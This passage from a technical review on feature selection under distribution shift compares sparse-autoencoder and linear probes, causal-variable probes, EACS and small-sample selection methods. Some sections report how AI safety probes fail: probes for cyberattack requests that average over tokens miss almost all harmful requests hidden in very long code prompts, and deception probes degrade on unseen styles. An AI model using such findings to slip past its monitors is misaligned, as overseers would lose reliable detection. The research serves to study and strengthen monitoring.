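| Activations rebuilt by an SAE tuned on chats | 0.998 | 0.960 |

Losing the information that the standard SAE discarded lowered performance by 0.002 in-domain but by 0.048 after the shift. An analyst who checked only in-domain performance would have concluded that the SAE had discarded almost nothing useful.

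This test was somewhat unfair to SAEs. The baseline scored 0.999, so no selection of features could have shown a meaningful advantage. Smith and colleagues had also inspected SAE latents and noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the probes. Without that cleaning, the ordinary probe might have learned those differences and transferred less well. Finding such flaws may be a better use for SAEs than prediction, although Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws with ordinary logistic regression.

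Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have failed to learn the relevant ones. The SAE may also represent spurious patterns just as well as real ones, in which case using few latents would not protect against them. The team reduced its work on SAEs after this and other negative results.

### Is the dictionary at fault?

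Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that the failures come from badly learned dictionaries rather than from the idea of sparse concepts. They study new combinations of familiar concepts, on which linear probes can also fail.

In an invented example, two activations, x₁ and x₂, encode three concepts with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1), and each concept is either fully present or absent. The training texts contain either A and B, which gives (1, 1), or B and C, which gives (−1, 0). A logistic regression probe trained to detect A will predict that A is present when 2x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5, which is correct for every training text. A new text with A and C gives (0, −1) and a score of −1, so the probe misses A. Only this combination of concepts produces (0, −1), so a method that uses the three directions can identify A.

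An SAE can also fail on the new pair of concepts, because it learned its encoder from the old pairs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with a procedure that solves for the concepts separately for each input. This procedure recovered new combinations almost perfectly when it used the true dictionary, but it did not close the gap when it used the SAE's dictionary. The main fault was therefore in the directions the SAE had learned.

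The evidence from real models is more limited. On Pythia-70M, a small model, solving afresh with a better-learned dictionary was the only unsupervised method that beat probes on raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat one common type of SAE on all eight datasets. The tests with a true dictionary used synthetic concepts, so they cannot show that a concept like harmful intent has a clean direction that a better method could find.

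### Finding causal variables by intervention

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly, using features chosen by their effect on the output. In one task, PriceTag, the model must say whether a price lies between two bounds. A simple causal graph for this task compares the price with each bound and outputs yes if both comparisons succeed.

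Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the activations that carry a variable in such a graph. For the comparison with the upper bound, it works like this:

1. Take a base prompt, such as an $8 item with bounds of $5 and $10, and a source prompt, such as a $12 item with the same bounds. The correct answer to the base prompt is yes.
2. Run the model on both, and replace part of the base activations with the corresponding part of the source activations: r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source. The rows of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1. QᵀQ keeps the part of r along them, and I − QᵀQ keeps the rest.
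3. Let the model finish. If Q has captured the comparison with the upper bound, the answer should change to no.
4. Adjust Q over many pairs of prompts, so that the answers match the graph's predictions as often as possible. The share that match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Huang and colleagues then used the located variables to predict whether the model's answers were correct. Counterfactual simulation copies a variable's value from a new prompt into several prompts that the model has already answered correctly. If the resulting answers usually match the graph's predictions, the model probably handled the new prompt in its usual way, and its answer is probably right. Value probing, which needs less computation, trains a classifier to read the variable's value and treats an uncertain reading as a sign that the answer may be wrong. They also trained ordinary probes to predict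 correctness from the causal variables, from the last token of the prompt, or from "background" activations outside the causal variables.

The other tasks were identifying a person in a sentence (IOI), recalling facts (RAVEL), answering exam questions (MMLU) and following instructions (UnlearnHP). Each had two shifts. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. These are the ROC-AUCs for six of the ten shifts:

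| Task and shift | Model's confidence, best version | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variables | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| IOI, names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| RAVEL, another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, longer prompts | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
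| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompts | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved on earlier methods by 13.84% on average. Some of that gain comes from the method rather than the features. The probe results isolate the effect of the features, because the probes all use the same method. Over all ten shifts, probes averaged 0.78 with causal variables, 0.71 with the last token and 0.68 with background activations.

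On MMLU and UnlearnHP, the last token gave almost the same scores as the causal variables, as would happen if it already contained them. The comparison is more informative on PriceTag and RAVEL, where the two sets of features were equally good in-domain (about 0.96 and 0.90, respectively) but the causal variables were better on all four shifts, by 0.02 to 0.10. Causal theory predicts this pattern, but Nastl and Hardt did not find it in tabular data.

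However, the experimental design helped the causal features, because Huang and colleagues changed only details irrelevant to the task, such as the currency sign, so the rule for a correct answer stayed the same. The causal features also needed a causal graph that fitted the task. On MMLU without a shift, the model's own confidence scored 0.81 and counterfactual simulation 0.79, probably because questions on law and algebra share little beyond their multiple-choice format. Simulation also takes a lot of compute, since it runs the model again for every prompt that receives a copied value.

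### Readable features and causal features

The two sets of results differ partly because the probes predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict whether the model will succeed, and the activations help cause its answers. Harmful intent and the phrase "living room" are properties of the text, and the activations are their effects. In the terms used for diabetes, every input to the detectors of these properties is anti-causal, so there are no causal parents to select. Combining many imperfect effects is often the best way to detect their cause, which favours using all the activations.

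The selection methods differ too. Kantamneni and colleagues chose latents by their association with the label, but even a latent with a clear description may have no influence on the output. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) notes that selecting internal features by association does not establish causality, and tests its candidates by changing activations. Analysts could test SAE latents in the same way. The competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) allowed sets of latents as candidates for a causal variable and scored them by interchange interventions.

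A feature that passes such a test may still be a poor predictor. Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies DAS to models that judge computer code and likewise distinguishes between controlling the model's verdict and predicting whether the code works.

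A direct comparison would predict the same outcomes under the same shifts from SAE latents, from variables located by intervention, and from all the activations. The SAE studies did not select latents by intervention, and Huang and colleagues did not include SAEs.

### Longer inputs and new styles

Probes on all the activations can also fail badly. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, and the long test prompts contained large amounts of computer code, up to about a million tokens:

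| Probe | Missed requests, short prompts | Missed requests, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (learned weights for tokens) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest token score | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention, highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

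The first failure comes from averaging scores over the whole prompt. Suppose each token in a harmful request scores +5 and every other token scores −1. If the request has 100 tokens and the prompt contains 100 others, the average is +2. With 900,000 others, the average is almost exactly −1. Taking the highest single score avoids this dilution but gives a long harmless prompt many chances to trigger a false alarm. Averaging over each group of ten neighbouring tokens and then taking the highest average reduces both problems.

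Kramár and colleagues kept the same activations but combined them in a way that depends less on prompt length. This resembles the use of relative humidity in climate models. Training on long prompts instead worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

Longer inputs do not always cause such a collapse. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trained probes to estimate the range of a model's numerical predictions. A probe trained only on sequences of 10 to 20 items was slightly less well calibrated on shorter and longer sequences than a probe trained on sequences of 3 to 40 items.

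Other tests changed the content. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested six models under three shifts: new vocabulary, new distracting text and a new amount of interfering information. Under each shift, a probe predicted every model's errors better than the model's own confidence did, with an average advantage of 0.100. When two shifts were combined, the probe kept an advantage on five of the six models.

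Probes for deception were less reliable. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes had a perfect ROC-AUC in-domain, but the best score on two new datasets combined was 0.722. One new dataset resembled the training data in that its honest and deceptive examples contained identical answers and differed only in the instructions before them, and the best probe scored 0.992 on it. On the second, where the answers themselves were deceptive, the best score was 0.706. Another group's probe scored 0.964 on the second dataset with a much larger model, so model size may explain some of the low score.

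Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, gives more importance to the training text. With standard training, probes on Google's Gemma 3 models scored above 0.96 on clean tests but were fragile when test conditions differed from training, and using larger models did not help. After training on varied writing styles, the probes averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from their training text, on both the 4-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models.

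## How should features be chosen when some data from the new conditions are available?

Kumar made deception probes more reliable without using any text in the styles they were tested on. Analysts who have data from the deployment domain can also choose features to suit that domain, even if the data include inputs but no outcomes.

### Choosing a subset from unlabelled inputs

A proxy for an unmeasured cause helps under some shifts and hurts under others, so no fixed set of features is best everywhere. Zuo and Wang therefore choose the features separately for each domain. Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS), needs labelled data from many training domains and a batch of unlabelled inputs from the deployment domain:

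1. List the candidate subsets of features. Fit one predictor for each subset to the pooled training data, and keep these predictors fixed from then on.
2. Summarise the inputs in each training domain with a few numbers, such as the standard deviation of each feature and the correlations between features.
3. Measure the error of every predictor in every training domain.
4. Train a selector that turns a domain's summary into a weight for each subset. Its objective is the average error of the weighted choices, so confusing two nearly equal subsets costs little.
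5. Compute the same summary from the deployment inputs. Use the subset with the largest weight, or average the predictions by weight.

The method does not need to know which features are causes. Zuo and Wang tried it on their earlier example, in which C₂ is a measured cause and X is a proxy for the unmeasured cause C₁. Extra noise on X raises its standard deviation and weakens its correlation with C₂, and the selector, a small decision tree, can learn to drop X when this happens. The table gives mean squared errors:

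| Training data | EACS | C₂ only | C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 domains for each of three kinds of shift, 100 cases each | 2.11 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| Shifts at most half as large as the largest in deployment | 2.10 | 3.49 | 2.33 |
| No shifts | 2.42 | 3.83 | 2.42 |
| 5 cases per domain and ten times the outcome noise | 3.96 | 4.08 | 3.34 |

In the top row, using X at all lowers the error by 1.09, and choosing when to use it lowers the error by another 0.18. EACS performed well under shifts larger than those in training. But when no training domain had a disturbed proxy, it could not learn when to drop X and did no better than always using both features. With little data and a noisy outcome, it did worse than always using both.

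### Bike rentals and incomes

Zuo and Wang compared EACS with fixed models and with a more flexible alternative, a contextual predictor, in which every coefficient can change with the domain's summary. They used two real datasets:

| Method | Mean squared error, bike rentals | Mean squared error, log income |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on all features | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Lasso | 35.09 | 0.6168 |
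| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| EACS | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

For the bike data, where each day is a domain, the candidates are the 16 subsets of the four weather variables. EACS reduced the error of ordinary regression by 3.7%, while the contextual predictor reduced it by 13.4%. In every round of testing, the version of EACS that did best in validation averaged the subsets instead of picking one. EACS's gain therefore came more from adjusting how much the predictions relied on each weather variable than from leaving any variable out.

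The income data have 51 domains (US states and Puerto Rico) and 590 input columns, far too many columns to list the subsets. Zuo and Wang used a version of EACS that multiplies each column by a domain-dependent weight between 0 and 1. It reduced the error by only 0.4% compared with ordinary regression. They note that this is small relative to the variation between groups of held-out states, which had a standard deviation of about 0.02. A state-by-state comparison would be fairer, because some states are harder to predict for every method. Even if the gain is real, it would rarely justify the extra work.

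The contextual predictor's flexibility can also lead to large errors. With a simpler summary of each state, made of averages, standard deviations and the share of people in each category, its error averaged 1.18. Most of the increase came from Alaska, where its error was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for ordinary regression. Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states, so the predictor had to extrapolate its coefficients. EACS can only choose between fixed predictors or shrink their coefficients, which limits such errors.

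Simulations showed the same pattern. The contextual predictor was more accurate than EACS when there were few features and the training shifts were as large as those in deployment. EACS was more accurate when the data included at least five irrelevant features or the training shifts were much weaker than those in deployment.

### Two shifts that look the same

Unlabelled inputs cannot always show which features to use. Suppose analysts have fitted the two models in the proxy example to undisturbed data. The deployment domain then has either more variation in the unmeasured cause C₁ or more noise on the proxy X:

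| Change in deployment | Variance of X | Variance of Y | Error with C₂ | Error with C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra variance of 8 in C₁ | 11 | 11 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 8 on X | 11 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |

The joint distribution of C₂ and X is the same in both rows, but X is valuable in the top row and harmful in the bottom. No method that uses only the inputs can choose correctly in both cases, and Zuo and Wang note that this applies to the contextual predictor too. Shifts in averages cause the same problem, because a rise in the average of X may or may not come from a rise in C₁.

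Knowledge of the field may answer the question, for example if a hospital knows that it has just replaced the instrument that measures X. Otherwise analysts have to weigh the risks, and with these figures, keeping X gives the lower expected error if the chance that C₁ has changed is above 19%. Outcomes would be more informative because their variance is 11 in one scenario and 3 in the other, so twenty labelled cases would usually be enough to tell them apart.

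### A few labelled cases

Kostin and colleagues study how best to use a small labelled sample from the deployment domain alongside plentiful training data. In their main example, an outcome has two causes and two symptoms. In deployment, a shift of unknown size t acts directly on both causes and on one of the symptoms, while the other symptom keeps the same relation to the outcome. The mean squared errors of linear models fitted to the training data are:

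| Features | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Causes and both symptoms | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

Using all the features is best until t reaches about 1.2. Even analysts who know the whole causal graph, and know which variables shift, cannot choose between the last two rows without an idea of t. Their knowledge gives them a short list of candidates, and the labelled cases help them choose from it:

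1. Fit a linear model to the training data for each candidate subset, always including the full set.
2. Split the labelled deployment cases in half. Fit a separate model to the first half alone, and discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from those of this model. If no candidate is left, use the deployment-only model.
3. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted blend that favours those with lower errors.
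4. Discard candidates whose predictions are too far from the blend, and repeat the blending with the rest. If nothing more drops out, use the blend. If every candidate would drop out, use the one closest to the blend.

Discarding candidates in step 2 protects against training data that would make predictions worse overall. The final error is at most of the same order as the guaranteed error bound for a model fitted only to the deployment cases.

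The number of labelled cases needed depends on the margin, which is the difference in deployment error between a candidate and the best candidate. Kostin and colleagues prove that their procedure can match the best candidate once the margins exceed the order of log(M)/n, where M is the number of candidates left after step 2 and n is the number of labelled cases. For a margin of 0.05, n must be of order 1/0.05 = 20, ignoring constants and logarithms. Naive cross-validation picks the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled cases. Its usual guarantee requires a margin of order 1/√n, so the same margin of 0.05 requires about 1/0.05² = 400 cases.

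The number of observations needed to detect a given difference in error between two candidates is roughly proportional to D, the average squared difference between their predictions. If the outcome varies around the midpoint of those predictions with a variance of 1, the measured difference between the candidates' mean squared errors has a standard error of about 2√(D/n), where n is the number of observations from the new conditions. For a margin of 0.05 to be twice its standard error, n must be about 6,400 × D.

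If the candidates make very different predictions, with D = 1, choosing between them takes 6,400 cases. But analysts can instead blend the two equally, which gives an error D/4 = 0.25 below the average of the candidates' errors. If the better candidate is already the best possible linear model for the deployment domain, D equals the margin and n falls to 320, so the number of cases naive selection requires is also proportional to 1/margin. The figures of 20 and 400 therefore compare worst-case guarantees, and they omit constants that can be large (16 in this calculation).

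The theory also applies only to linear regression with bounded variables, and only when the best candidate is close to the best linear model for the deployment domain. The number of labelled cases must exceed a minimum that grows roughly as d log d, where d is the number of features. For the 25 features in the diabetes survey, this is about 80, ignoring constant factors, so the minimum would matter more than the margin of 0.05.

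At least with two candidates, no other method can work reliably with substantially fewer cases. Kostin and colleagues prove that if n is well below 1/margin, any method that picks one of the two has a fixed chance of picking the worse one in some situations. Blending the two doesn't avoid the problem, because it can still leave an error proportional to the margin. It is not known whether the factor log(M) is necessary with more than two candidates.

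The log(M) factor limits how much causal knowledge can help. Reducing all 34 million subsets of 25 features to two candidates cuts log(M) from 17.3 to 0.7, so the required sample shrinks by a factor of 25 at most. The reduction is smaller if step 2 would have discarded most subsets anyway. In simulations of the example with two symptoms, the length of the candidate list mattered mainly for moderate shifts, where longer lists gave larger errors with four labelled cases and the differences shrank with eight. For small and large shifts, searching all 16 subsets worked about as well as starting from full causal knowledge.

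### Tests on real data

Kostin and colleagues tested the procedure on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured lamp, polarising filters and sensors. They predicted one sensor reading from the other variables, using 10,000 measurements from each of three training domains. The candidates were the subsets of variables that passed the test used in invariant causal prediction (ICP). In a new domain with a strong shift, a model fitted to all the training data had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and then ICP. The procedure had a low error with few labelled cases and beat naive selection with more.

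They also predicted brightness from photographs taken inside the tunnel. As the labelled sample grew, their procedure's error moved from that of the best candidate to that of the model trained only on deployment cases. Naive selection sometimes did worse than the deployment-only model. The 21 candidates were models trained in different ways on the same image features, so the result supports the blending procedure but is not evidence about choosing features.

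A third test involved predicting the activity of one gene from nine others, with between 5 and 60 labelled cases from the deployment domain. ICP accepted no subset of the nine genes, so all 512 subsets were used as candidates. The test therefore involved no causal knowledge, and it measured errors on only 62 cases.

These experiments do not fully test the theory either. The procedure needs two constants to decide which candidates are too far away. Kostin and colleagues estimated them from the labelled cases using the rule that worked best in practice, but that rule may not satisfy the theorem's conditions. An analyst would have to trust that it also works on a new dataset.

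### Validation without deployment data

If analysts have no data from the deployment domain, they can imitate deployment by holding out whole domains. Holding out random cases is not enough, because the training data still include other cases from the same domains. In ecology, even variables derived from paintings passed tests on random cases. In the intensive-care records, testing on a random mix of years hid much of the drop in performance caused by the new record system.

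Zuo and Wang's tests on bikes and incomes provide a template:

1. Divide the domains into blocks, and set one block aside as the final test.
2. Divide the other domains into three groups. For each candidate method or feature set, train on two groups and measure the error on the third, until each group has been the test group once.
3. Pick the candidate with the lowest average error and refit it to all the domains outside the final block.
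4. Measure its error on the final block.
5. Repeat with each of the other blocks as the final test.

Even simple preparation, such as putting variables on a common scale, should use only the training domains.

The split should also resemble the planned deployment. Analysts should hold out hospitals if they will apply the model to new hospitals, and the latest years if they will apply it next year. Zuo and Wang divided the bike data into five blocks of 146 consecutive days, so the training data included later days for every held-out block except the last. This split resembles filling a gap in the records more than forecasting. The contextual predictor's lead might be smaller in a real forecast, since Zuo and Wang attribute part of it to having training days from both years.

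For incomes, the states were put into blocks alphabetically, which is close to grouping them at random. That is reasonable if the next state will be much like the others. To prepare for a place as unusual as Alaska, analysts should hold out their most unusual domains and look at the worst result as well as the average.

The domains used for the final test must play no part in the selection, because the winning feature set's score is partly luck. Suppose 100 feature sets are equally good, and chance shifts each set's accuracy in a held-out domain independently, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. The search through 2,000 sets of climate variables had this problem, since it scored the sets on the same continents it used to pick the winner. An untouched domain gives an unbiased score, but only until analysts use that score to make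 a decision.

The number of domains usually limits this kind of validation more than the number of cases does. If two feature sets are equally good and the domains are independent, a given set has a one in eight chance of beating the other in all of three held-out domains, and a one in 32 chance in all of five. A hospital group with three sites therefore cannot learn much about which set transfers better, even with millions of records. Held-out domains also cannot show the effect of a change that has not occurred in any of them.

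### When a feature is no longer recorded

One such change is the disappearance of an input. A hospital may stop ordering a test, or a survey may drop a question. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, measured the damage on 12 public datasets. They trained models on all the features, then removed some of them from the test data and filled each gap with the feature's average in training, or with its most common value if it was a category. These are average changes relative to each model's performance with every feature present:

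| Share of features missing | Accuracy, XGBoost | Accuracy, CatBoost | Accuracy, neural network | Error, XGBoost | Error, CatBoost | Error, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −8% | −4% | −2% | +23% | +25% | +3% |
| 40% | −22% | −11% | −6% | +59% | +64% | +8% |
| 60% | −26% | −16% | −11% | +84% | +92% | +13% |

The accuracy columns cover tasks with two possible outcomes, and the error columns cover numerical predictions. CatBoost, like XGBoost, adds up the predictions of many decision trees. The neural network seems far more robust, but it was less accurate to begin with. With 60% of the features missing, CatBoost still ranked first of the 20 models on the numerical tasks, while the neural network ranked tenth.

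Cheng and colleagues found that losses were larger when the missing features were more strongly correlated with the outcome. The correlation between the size of the loss and the missing features' summed correlations with the outcome was 0.74. Removing a weakly related feature sometimes improved the predictions.

Models retrained without the missing features did better than models that received filled-in values. In the proxy example, if X disappears and analysts fill in its average of zero, the prediction 1.5C₂ + 0.5X becomes 1.5C₂. The coefficient of 1.5 is right only when the model also uses X, so the error is 2.25, compared with 2 for a model fitted to C₂ alone.

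A larger feature set is more likely to lose at least one feature. If each feature has an independent 2% chance of disappearing in a given year, the chance of losing at least one is 8% for a model with four features and 40% for a model with 25. Each loss may do less harm in the larger model, because other features can carry some of the same information. Cheng and colleagues varied the share of features removed rather than the size of the set, so their results do not show which effect is stronger. In practice, features also disappear in groups, as when the Boston hospital replaced every measurement code at once.

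Analysts can fit spare models in advance for use when features are missing, much as EACS fits a predictor for each subset. For 25 features, 25 spare models cover the loss of any single one, and a few more can cover the loss of groups of features that come from the same laboratory, survey or record system. Analysts can then use the full set while every feature is available, provided that someone notices when one goes missing.
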